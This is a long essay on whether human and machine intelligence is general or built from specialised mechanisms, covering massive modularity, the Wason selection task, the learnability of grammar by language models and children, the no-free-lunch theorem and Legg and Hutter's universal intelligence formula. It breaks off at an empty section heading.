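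People also inherit knowledge through their culture. A child in a foraging band doesn't have to experiment to find out which roots need soaking to remove the poison, because earlier generations did that and passed on what they learned. Culture works less well where the teachers' interests differ from the learner's, which makes Hamilton's rule a well-chosen example.

A system with no built-in knowledge of what matters has to search through every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A forager with ten possible actions at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. At a thousand plans a second, checking the six-step plans would take about 17 minutes, and checking the twelve-step plans would take nearly 32 years. If innate knowledge about food leaves only two sensible actions at each step, only 4,096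 twelve-step plans remain, and checking them takes about four seconds.

The arithmetic is sound, and any mind needs some way of ignoring most of its options. But the rule that does this doesn't have to be about food. "Don't undo the step you have just taken", "start with what worked last time" and "work backwards from the goal" are useful in almost any domain. Suppose these rules leave four actions at each step, where knowledge about food left two. Checking the forager's roughly 17 million twelve-step plans then takes just under five hours, compared with four seconds using knowledge about food and 32 years using neither. Selection could well have favoured adding the specialised rule for a problem that came up every day, while the general rules would have made rarer problems manageable.

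The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another answer from Samuels to the search argument. A mechanism can have access to everything a person knows without consulting all of it each time, just as someone with a library card doesn't have to read every book. Thinking can therefore be efficient without limiting each mechanism to information about one domain.

Cosmides and Tooby allow that some mechanisms may be domain-general, provided these exist alongside specialised mechanisms with their own procedures or representations. This position is more moderate than their reputation suggests. A general reasoner with innate motives and innate knowledge comes close to meeting their condition.

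### Four cards and a cassava root

The best-known experimental evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing A, G, 7 and 8. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other?

The answer is A and 8, because only an A paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 7 is pointless, because the rule allows a G behind it. Sperber, Cara and Girotto report in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995) that only around 10% of people get this right. Most choose A and 7, or A alone.

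People do much better when the rule concerns what someone is allowed to do. When asked to enforce a minimum drinking age, most people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the under-age person's glass. Cosmides proposed in 1989 that this was because humans have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. Such a mechanism would be useful because cooperation can't last long among people who never notice cheats. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, she invented a tribe whose men prize cassava root as an aphrodisiac but may eat it only if they have a tattoo on their face. Most participants correctly chose to check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, although they had never heard of the rule.

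Sperber and colleagues explain the results by how people understand sentences. In their view, participants work out what the speaker means and choose the cards relevant to that, with hardly any reasoning about the cards themselves. "If there is an A, there is a 7" sounds like an announcement that some cards have an A and a 7, so people look at those two. A rule about drinking sounds like a ban on under-age drinkers, so people look for under-age drinkers. If so, it should be possible to make the puzzle easy in any domain by finding a context in which the rule amounts to denying that certain cases exist.

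They tested this with stories that had no bargain in them. In the first, journalists suspect the leader of a sect of creating "virgin mothers" by artificial insemination, and he replies that if a woman of the sect has a child, she has had sex. Of 27 computer science students in Paris, 78% chose the right cards for this story and 26% for a standard version with letters and numbers. Because these versions differed in many ways, including length, the second experiment used the same setting for both groups. A woman says that bachelors won't be interested in children, then bets that if a volunteer for a childcare scheme is male, he is married. Eleven of 17 students in Trieste (65%) chose the right cards. When she instead bet that male volunteers would be dark-haired, 3 of 19 students did (16%).

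Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, add a version of the task in which a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. In this version 70% of participants succeeded, compared with 25% when the prince said that everyone over 65 had no job. They also report an experiment in which participants checked travellers against a rule requiring cholera immunisation. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the cards that could reveal a violation, but only 15% did when it had lapsed. The cholera result is weaker evidence against Cosmides than it appears, because a lapsed rule has no violators for a cheat detector to find.

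Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied in 2000 that relevance might guide people's choices in general, but that a specialised mechanism would override it whenever the problem involved cheating. That is possible, but then researchers can't tell from a high score on the cassava problem which mechanism produced it. Sperber and Girotto conclude that the experiments rely almost entirely on the four cards and so have not yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) still hold the hypothesis, and describe reasoning about social exchange as fitting its task like a key in a lock. Some researchers have looked for support in studies of brain damage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties.

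The experiments are evidence against the idea that people apply one set of logical rules equally well to every subject. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of general mechanism. Sperber and Girotto themselves believe in an evolved module for understanding what other people mean, but such a module has to work on sentences about any subject, including cassava, volunteers and princes.

### Who sends the problem to the right module?

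Even if people do have a cheat detector, something must first recognise that a situation is an exchange and not a gift, a threat or a game. Fodor raised this objection to massive modularity in 2000. The mechanism that sorts situations and sends each to the right module has to consider situations of every kind, so it can't itself be domain-specific.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett suggested a way around this in 2005, using enzymes as his model. Enzymes float in a mixture of chemicals, and each acts only on molecules that fit its shape, so no dispatcher has to send molecules to the right enzyme. Similarly, the perceptual systems might pool their results in a shared workspace, where each module picks up whatever matches its template. This removes the need for a dispatcher, but the workspace has to hold every kind of content.

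People also combine what they know about different domains. A woman can think that the man who cheated her last year is standing behind the poisonous tree, which draws on her knowledge of social exchange, space and botany. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has defended massive modularity at length, suggests that language combines this knowledge, because a sentence can join words from any domain. He may well be right, but language would then be a general tool for thought.

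### Specialised by evolution or by experience

Adults clearly have some specialised mental mechanisms. Brain damage can destroy the ability to recognise faces or see motion while leaving the rest of the mind more or less intact. It is harder to tell whether these mechanisms evolved or developed through experience.

Around 2000 the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues published experiments on ferrets. They operated on newborn animals so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the brain. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their layout was less orderly. In one experiment the team rewired only one side of the brain and used the normal side to teach the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light then appeared where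 the rewired side would process it, the ferrets treated it as a light. What a patch of cortex becomes good at therefore depends heavily on the signals it receives. But the eyes and their normal wiring are still products of evolution, and they ordinarily ensure that the visual cortex gets visual signals.

Reading is an even better example, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it. Yet the neuroscientists Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene found that in literate people a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words, and that it lies in nearly the same place whatever script they read. Damage there can leave people able to write but unable to read what they have just written. Reading is also fast and involuntary, as anyone can confirm by trying to look at a familiar word without reading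 it. It therefore has several of the features on Fodor's list, even though children spend years learning it. Speed, automatic operation and a fixed location don't prove that a mechanism evolved for its present job.

The reading region's location is predictable, though. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. In a 2016 paper, they reported that each child's brain connections at five predicted where the reading region would appear. Learning to read apparently takes over cortex that already has suitable connections to visual and language areas.

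Even the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example of a mental module, depends partly on upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from the 1960s that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are almost immune to it. It also reports that the brain region once thought to handle only faces is active when people look at cars and birds.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes builds a general theory on cases like reading. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that people acquire many distinctively human mechanisms from their culture, including those for imitation and for understanding other minds. In her account, they inherit mostly powerful general learning processes, along with tendencies that steer an infant's attention towards faces and voices. Heyes accepts that adult minds contain specialised mechanisms, but thinks that general learning produces them.

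Reading shows that learning can build a specialised mechanism, though it isn't typical of everything Heyes wants to explain. Children need years of deliberate teaching to read but pick up speech without lessons. Many defenders of massive modularity could accept much of her theory, because they no longer insist that modules are innate. But the more specialisation they attribute to learning, the less the argument from evolution supports Pinker, since a learner that can build a reading mechanism in a few years can presumably build others.

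### Calculus and aircraft

The ability to differentiate a function did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for prehistoric life. He concluded that some higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

Cosmides and Tooby treat abilities such as chess, programming and statistics as side effects of an assortment of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. Studying a mechanism's side effects won't explain how it works. Cosmides and Tooby also say that people are generally bad at these activities. Most people are, but some are skilled enough to design an airliner, and the theory has to explain their ability too.

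Pinker took up Wallace's puzzle in *The cognitive niche* (2010). The first half of his answer uses an idea that Tooby developed with Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poison, speed and armour, and their enemies normally need many generations to evolve a way past them, but humans can think of one in an afternoon. Pinker quotes a description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who smoke an armadillo out of its burrow, find the other exits by watching for smoke, and seal them. Once, when they couldn't locate the animal by listening, one hunter pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so the others could hear where to dig. To live like this, people need a rough understanding of objects, forces, living things and other minds, as well as language and cooperation. Pinker calls this way of life a niche, which consists of the opportunity that any environment offers to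 someone who can work out its causes and effects, rather than a particular climate or habitat.

The other half is what Pinker calls metaphorical abstraction, the ability to apply ideas about space and force to things that have neither. He uses it to explain how minds suited to hunting came to do physics. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from three o'clock to four. They say that Rose forced the door open and that she forced herself to go. Pinker thinks such phrases are signs of a real mental ability. He cites a child who asked "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which the child couldn't have copied from an adult, and experiments in which thinking about space interfered with thinking about time and possession.

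The borrowed ideas are useful because their logic carries over to new subjects. Just as an object that has moved from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X, a book that Michael has given Lisa is now Lisa's and no longer Michael's. A position in space works like the value of a variable, and a push works like a cause, so someone who can reason about positions and pushes already has the beginnings of scientific thought. The mind can combine these simple ideas into more complicated ones, much as grammar combines words.

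The early history of flight fits this account quite well. The Wright brothers made bicycles, and they expected a pilot to lean into a turn like a cyclist, while many of their rivals wanted an aircraft that would stay level by itself. They also depended on tables, tools and mathematics that other people had worked out over centuries, so the aeroplane is evidence about human culture as much as about individual minds.

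Pinker's explanation is plausible, but it still requires general mechanisms. To notice that ownership behaves like location, a person needs a memory that can match the structure of ideas from any two domains. To build new ideas out of the parts, they need a way to combine ideas regardless of subject. Someone better at either would be better at law, chemistry and engineering, so each is a general capability. Pinker writes that metaphorical abstraction evolved to "multiply the opportunities for cognitive inference" outside the domains the mind's models were first adapted to.

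He could answer that analogy and combination are just two more mechanisms, each with its own job. That is correct in Barrett and Kurzban's sense of "module". He could add that analogy is limited by the ideas people already have, and that they find quantum mechanics so hard because nothing in ordinary experience behaves like it. Pinker stresses in the same paper that science doesn't come naturally. Untrained people's intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory, and in most times and places people have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many". So the general part of the mind depends heavily on specialised parts, and it works better in some areas than in others. Even so, it has allowed people to progress from reasoning about armadillo burrows to developing quantum mechanics. Forecasts about AI largely concern abilities of that sort, such as science and engineering, which have no evolutionary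 history of their own.

### From evolved minds to built ones

Cosmides and Tooby rightly say that natural selection "had no crystal ball" and could not have rewarded an ancestor for being able to solve problems that nobody had yet met. An AI company can select for that ability by testing its models on problems that were not in their training and keeping the version that does best. It can then sell that version to customers whose needs it can't foresee. Even if natural selection had produced only specialists, it would not follow that engineers must do the same.

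The arguments about knowledge and success are also weaker when applied to machines. A language model can draw on what many people have written, and its designers can give a single learner many goals.

The search argument applies fully to machines, because a faster machine can check plans that are only a few steps longer. Every learning machine therefore needs an inductive bias. We can't infer from human evolution how broad that bias can be in a machine with a different body, energy supply and history.

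Evidence about people likewise does not settle how a language model works. Even if humans have a general mechanism for analogy, a model may lack one, or may draw analogies in another way. Humans do show that a physical system can contain many specialised mechanisms and still learn to do things that none of them evolved to do. Finding specialised parts inside an AI would therefore not show that its abilities are narrow. That would depend on whether it could use those parts on new kinds of problems.

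## Language as a test case

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker argued that natural selection equipped people to talk, much as it equipped spiders to spin webs. Every human society has a complex language, and children master most of its grammar without lessons before they start school. Even Fodor, who thought that most reasoning was general, counted language among the mind's special-purpose parts. If any human skill depends on a domain-specific mechanism, grammar is a good candidate.

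Language models learn grammar without anyone building in nouns, verbs or a rule for forming questions, and the same training procedure also works on computer code. They are therefore a direct test of whether grammar requires a mechanism designed for it.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky is responsible for the best-known argument that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. It starts from the fact that what children hear fits many possible rules. For example, "The girl is tired" becomes "Is the girl tired?" A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

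- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the main clause's "is" to the front.

The two rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "The girl who is singing is tired". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the girl who singing is tired?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main clause's "is" produces the correct question, "Is the girl who is singing tired?" To follow the correct rule, a child has to treat "the girl who is singing" as a single phrase.

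Children do learn the correct rule. In a 1987 experiment, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children aged three to four and a half formed 38% of such questions correctly, while older children, up to nearly six, managed 80%. Yet children rarely hear the sentences that would show them which rule is right. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these make up less than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children. Parents seldom correct grammar, either. Chomsky concluded that children must start with an inductive bias towards rules about phrases, and that this bias is specific to language.

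The shortage of examples may be less severe than it sounds. A child who hears 30 million words in five-word sentences hears six million sentences, so even if only 0.01% of them were relevant, the child would hear 600 examples. Children also get indirect evidence, such as hearing "she" used in place of "the girl who is singing", which suggests that those words belong together. And a bias towards nested structure need not be specific to language, since plans also have steps within steps. The argument is a good reason to think that children have some bias, but more evidence is needed to show that the bias concerns only grammar.

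### The past-tense debate

Long before language models existed, researchers argued about whether neural networks could learn grammar. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small network that turned the sounds of an English verb into those of its past tense. It had no rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions. For a time during training, it added "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do when they start saying "comed".

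In a long critique published in 1988, Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the childlike phase began when the experimenters enlarged the training vocabulary from ten verbs, most of them irregular, to 420. The network also did badly on verbs it had not seen, and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince thought people had a rule that works on any verb, along with a memory for exceptions. They suggested that many of the network's faults would affect any neural network.

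Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell tried again with a modern network that reads a word one sound at a time (*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, 2018). It did well on real verbs left out of its training, and they concluded that such networks invalidate many of the 1988 criticisms. So Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network but generalised too far from it.

Kirov and Cotterell set aside the question of whether networks learn and use rules. Producing the right forms doesn't show that a network works as people do. One way to investigate this is to compare the network's answers for invented verbs with people's. Pinker and Sandeep Prasada made this comparison with the original network in 1993, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022).

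### Grammar from a child's share of text

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about learning from limited data, so a model trained on much of the internet can't refute it. Since 2023, researchers have competed in an annual contest called BabyLM to train the best model on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two main categories and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

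The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score around 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. These scores are close to human performance, but BLiMP covers grammar in general, including many constructions that children hear all the time.

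Yang and colleagues tested the constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. Besides yes/no questions, they used:

- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word can't be moved out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding**, which determines who "himself" or "herself" refers to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, and "himself" would be wrong.
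- **"Wanna"**, which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on texts of several sizes. Before training on the texts of 10 to 50 million words, they removed the sentences that directly showed the correct rule. They also trained a simple program that only counts how often sequences of up to five words occur. The table shows the percentage of pairs each got right, with the original GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for comparison.

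| Construction | Sequence counter, 10M words | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 50M words | Transformer, 100M words | GPT-2, 40 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 61 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Islands | 58 | 68 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Binding | 45 | 53 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 77 | 78 | 85 | 92 | 44 |

Yang and colleagues infer from the 10-million-word scores, all better than chance, that transformers can learn rules about phrases from indirect evidence. This is plausible for islands and binding, where the transformer beats the counter and improves with more text. For yes/no questions, though, the counter did better than the transformer, and more text didn't help until there was vastly more of it. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes come to roughly seven billion words. (It failed on "wanna" probably because people rarely write the word.)

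The much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test. Transformers can therefore learn all these constructions, but nobody has yet shown that they can do so from what a five-year-old has heard.

### How much text models need

Estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five range from about 6 million to 60 million. Pinker wrote on Aaronson's blog in 2022 that children get "pretty good after 3 years", whereas GPT-3 needed half a trillion words. That is 10,000 times as many as a child who has heard 50 million. Developers now typically use trillions of words, and two trillion would be 40,000 times the child's total.

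These totals overstate how much text a model needs to learn grammar, because it also learns chemistry, French and contract law from the same words. Bazin and colleagues find that models learn much of grammar within the first 10 million words. Learning the rarer constructions takes billions of words.

Other differences make the comparison less exact. BabyLM models commonly go through their text several times, up to the contest's limit of ten, while a child hears most sentences once. But children have help that a text-only model lacks. Pinker notes that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, so it seems to matter that someone talks to the child about what is going on around them.

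### Languages that no child could learn

In March 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors made a different objection in the *New York Times*. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", whereas people can learn only the possible ones. Linguists call a language impossible if it has rules that no human language has, such as placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb.

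Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering the BabyLM text in various ways and training a small GPT-2 network from scratch on each version. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The models did best on ordinary English, only slightly worse on reversed sentences and those with the counting rule, and much worse on shuffled sentences.

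Critics doubt that this shows a humanlike bias. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that any learner would find the two hardest languages difficult. One was a random shuffle, with no word order to learn. The other used a different shuffle for each sentence length, which made it many languages in one.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a flaw in the test of counting. The impossible version put the verb's ending four words after the verb, and the normal version put it right next to the verb, so the impossible version may have been harder to learn only because of the distance. A fairer comparison would be with a language that puts the ending after the verb's object. The ending would still be separated from the verb, but its position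 would depend on phrases instead of a word count.

The result may not hold for other languages either. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine real languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. However, *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) also tested several languages and found a partial preference for real ones. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that choices such as the amount of training text and the training settings could have changed their results. A preference that depends on such details is probably weak.

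It also shrinks in larger models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on the normal version:

| Change to English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +17% |
| Even-numbered units first, then odd | +30% | +10% |
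| Verb ending four words late | +33% | +1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | +10% | +3% |

The models differed in training as well as size. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the larger ones, which had already learned English, so learning the altered versions was more like an English speaker learning Pig Latin than a baby learning a first language. The table is good evidence that trained models are flexible, but it provides little evidence about the biases they started with.

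Evidence from humans is more limited than one might expect. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 study in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Defenders of innate grammar reply that people can learn such rules as puzzles, using other parts of the mind. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures.

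Either result is compatible with language models being general learners. If Chomsky is right that they learn any language equally well, they are poor models of how children learn but very general learners. If Kallini and colleagues are right, language models have a bias that suits human language, but it may also suit many other things.

### Whether transformers have a bias for language

Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for translation, but engineers have also used it for images, music and proteins, so the design can't depend on anything found only in sentences. Its main feature is attention, which lets the network use information from other positions in a sequence when it processes each one. In a sentence, this helps it link a verb to a distant subject.

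Transformers may still suit language better than some other networks. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that GPT-2 learned English better than some impossible languages, while the LSTM, an older kind of network, showed little difference. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 favours languages with information locality, where words that help predict one another tend to be close together. They attribute this bias to training the model to predict the next word. Futrell and Mahowald add that such a bias may be useful for many other tasks.

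The training task also affects which rule a network learns. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers train a network on questions that fit both of the rules about moving "is", then test it on questions that fit only the correct one. Earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule. Futrell and Mahowald report that models learned the correct rule from the same data when the training task was more realistic.

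Researchers can also add a bias on purpose. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model on artificial sequences that followed Chomsky's ideas about sentence structure but contained no real words. The model then needed 29% fewer training steps in total to predict English as well as one without this preparation. Starting with sequences of interleaved brackets, which have nothing to do with language, saved just as many steps, so the useful part of the bias may be quite abstract. A 29% saving is also tiny compared with a gap of thousands of times.

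### What the gap in data says about children

Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed to learn a language don't have to be strict rules or specific to language. This is hard to dispute for machines, because a procedure that nobody designed for grammar has learned even the constructions linguists considered hardest to learn, along with programming and chemistry. Pinker can therefore no longer use grammar as an example of a skill that only a purpose-built mechanism could produce.

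Bowers and Mitchell, by contrast, conclude that children must have innate biases that the models lack, because children learn from far less language. Bazin and colleagues are more cautious. They say that the small models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that grammar is innate. Children might have a special mechanism for grammar, or they might just be better at learning in general.

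The second explanation has some merit. People also learn the video game Dota 2 with far less practice than OpenAI Five needed, and humans presumably did not evolve a mechanism for playing it. If machines need more data than people to learn almost anything, their need for more text is weak evidence that humans have a mechanism specific to grammar.

The effect of age on language learning suggests that grammar depends partly on a domain-specific skill. Adults learn most things faster than small children do, but people who take up a language as adults rarely acquire a native speaker's grammar. This would be surprising if grammar depended only on general learning ability, though adults also get less practice and their first language interferes.

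A better test would be to train a model with no built-in grammar on a single pass through 50 million words and see whether it could form questions as well as a six-year-old. If it could, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would be much weaker.

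## Whether general intelligence can be defined mathematically

Learners need an inductive bias for every subject, not only for grammar. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that if all possible problems are given equal weight, no learning algorithm is better on average than any other at predicting cases it hasn't seen. Researchers call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and people who doubt that intelligence can be general often cite it.

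### Three lamps

In a simple example, a house has three lamps, each of which either works or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible houses. You switch on the first two lamps and then have to predict whether the third will light. The last two columns of the table show two ways of assigning probabilities to the eight houses.

| House | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | Equal weights | Shared fuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
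| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the first case, all eight houses have equal weight. Whatever the first two lamps do, exactly two houses match what you have seen, and they differ only in the third lamp. Predicting either "yes" or "no" is therefore right in one of them and wrong in the other. The first two lamps can behave in four ways, so any method of predicting is right in four of the eight houses. Someone who expects the third lamp to behave like the others does no better than someone who expects the opposite or tosses a coin.

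The argument works for any number of lamps. For every house in which an untried lamp lights, there is another that is identical except that this lamp stays dark. If all houses are weighted equally, trying some lamps therefore gives you no information about the others.

Now suppose that the lamps share a fuse, so that they often all work or all fail. The last column gives those two houses a weight of 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each. If the first two lamps light, only houses 1 and 2 remain, and the probability that the third will light is

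1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Someone who predicts that the third lamp will match whenever the first two agree, and guesses when they differ, is now right two thirds of the time. Someone who predicts the opposite is right one third of the time. The first person does better because their inductive bias fits the wiring, though neither person has become cleverer.

So a general learner is possible only in a world with structure, and only if its bias suits that structure. The bias can be broad, such as the assumption that patterns seen so far will probably continue. The theorem rules out a learner without any bias, but it leaves open whether one broad bias is enough for most real problems or each domain needs its own.

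Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy can't divide it among infinitely many tasks, because each task's share would shrink to nothing. This is a fair objection to universality, but as an argument for specialists it assumes that every task must be learned separately, which often isn't true. For example, a child can learn long multiplication with finite effort, and the method works for infinitely many problems.

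### Whether real problems share a structure

If real problems were like the equally weighted houses, nobody could learn anything. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how far real problems are from that case. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a long record of coin tosses has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out.

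Almost all possible data are like the coin tosses. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by even 21 bits, which is less than the space taken up by three letters of ordinary text. Averaging equally over all possible problems therefore means averaging over problems that consist almost entirely of noise.

Real data are different. The team trained networks to predict the labels in several collections of tables and photographs, then measured the space needed to store a compressed copy of the network and the information needed to correct its errors. For most of the collections, this was much less than the space needed for a plain list of the labels, so those labels must follow rules that are much shorter than the data.

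The next experiment tested whether a network designed for one domain has a bias that is useful in others. Convolutional networks are built for photographs, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned rows of tables into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables covered subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and the placement of columns next to each other had no meaning. The networks still did well, and a general preference for simple rules accounted for nearly all of their success.

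Language models are also biased towards simple sequences. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as *i* goes up from 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would. Some of the bias therefore comes from the models' design, though training strengthens it.

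Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how much bias to build into a model. They are right that the theorems give no reason to expect a separate learner for each domain, but their evidence has limits. A convolutional network that does well on flight-delay data may lose to a program designed for tabular data. A short rule can also be hard to find. For example, a short program can encrypt a message, but the output looks like noise to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out some simple procedures.

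### A formula for universal intelligence

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined "a normative model" of general intelligence, an account of what an ideally intelligent agent would do. In his second exchange with Pinker, Aaronson mentioned that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had discussed the subject at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Legg and Hutter had already published a formula for intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

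They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pinker's definition is close to this, but he mentions only "a goal" and "an environment".

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to find out which actions bring rewards, as a dog does in training. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

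The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, including its rules for giving rewards.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
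- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the resulting score.

For example, if there are only two environments, one that takes 5 bits to describe and one that takes 10, their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the possible reward in each environment scores about 0.016. A specialist that earns all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one scores about 0.001.

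For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. It picks the best action so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue can do nothing.

Legg and Hutter then improve the basic learner step by step. Some environments reward the agent only for doing something different from last time, so it benefits from remembering its previous action. In another, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a tiny reward or climb for none, but sliding down then gives 16 times the reward of resting. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. Memory and planning are general capabilities because each raises the score in many environments.

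The highest-scoring agent on the scale is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and treats the simpler ones as more likely. It then works out the consequences of every possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

The formula avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it doesn't weight all environments equally. It relies on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle in treating 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8.

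Pinker's remark was therefore wrong when he made it. AIXI is a normative model with unlimited computing power. It is consistent with his point that no system knows the laws of its world in advance, because it has to learn them from observation.

However, the formula doesn't refute his deeper claim. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its behaviour, and they accept that a huge table of ready-made answers could score highly. A collection of a thousand separate programs could too. Υ therefore defines "general intelligence" exactly but doesn't show that any single property produces it in real people or machines.

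### Problems with the formula

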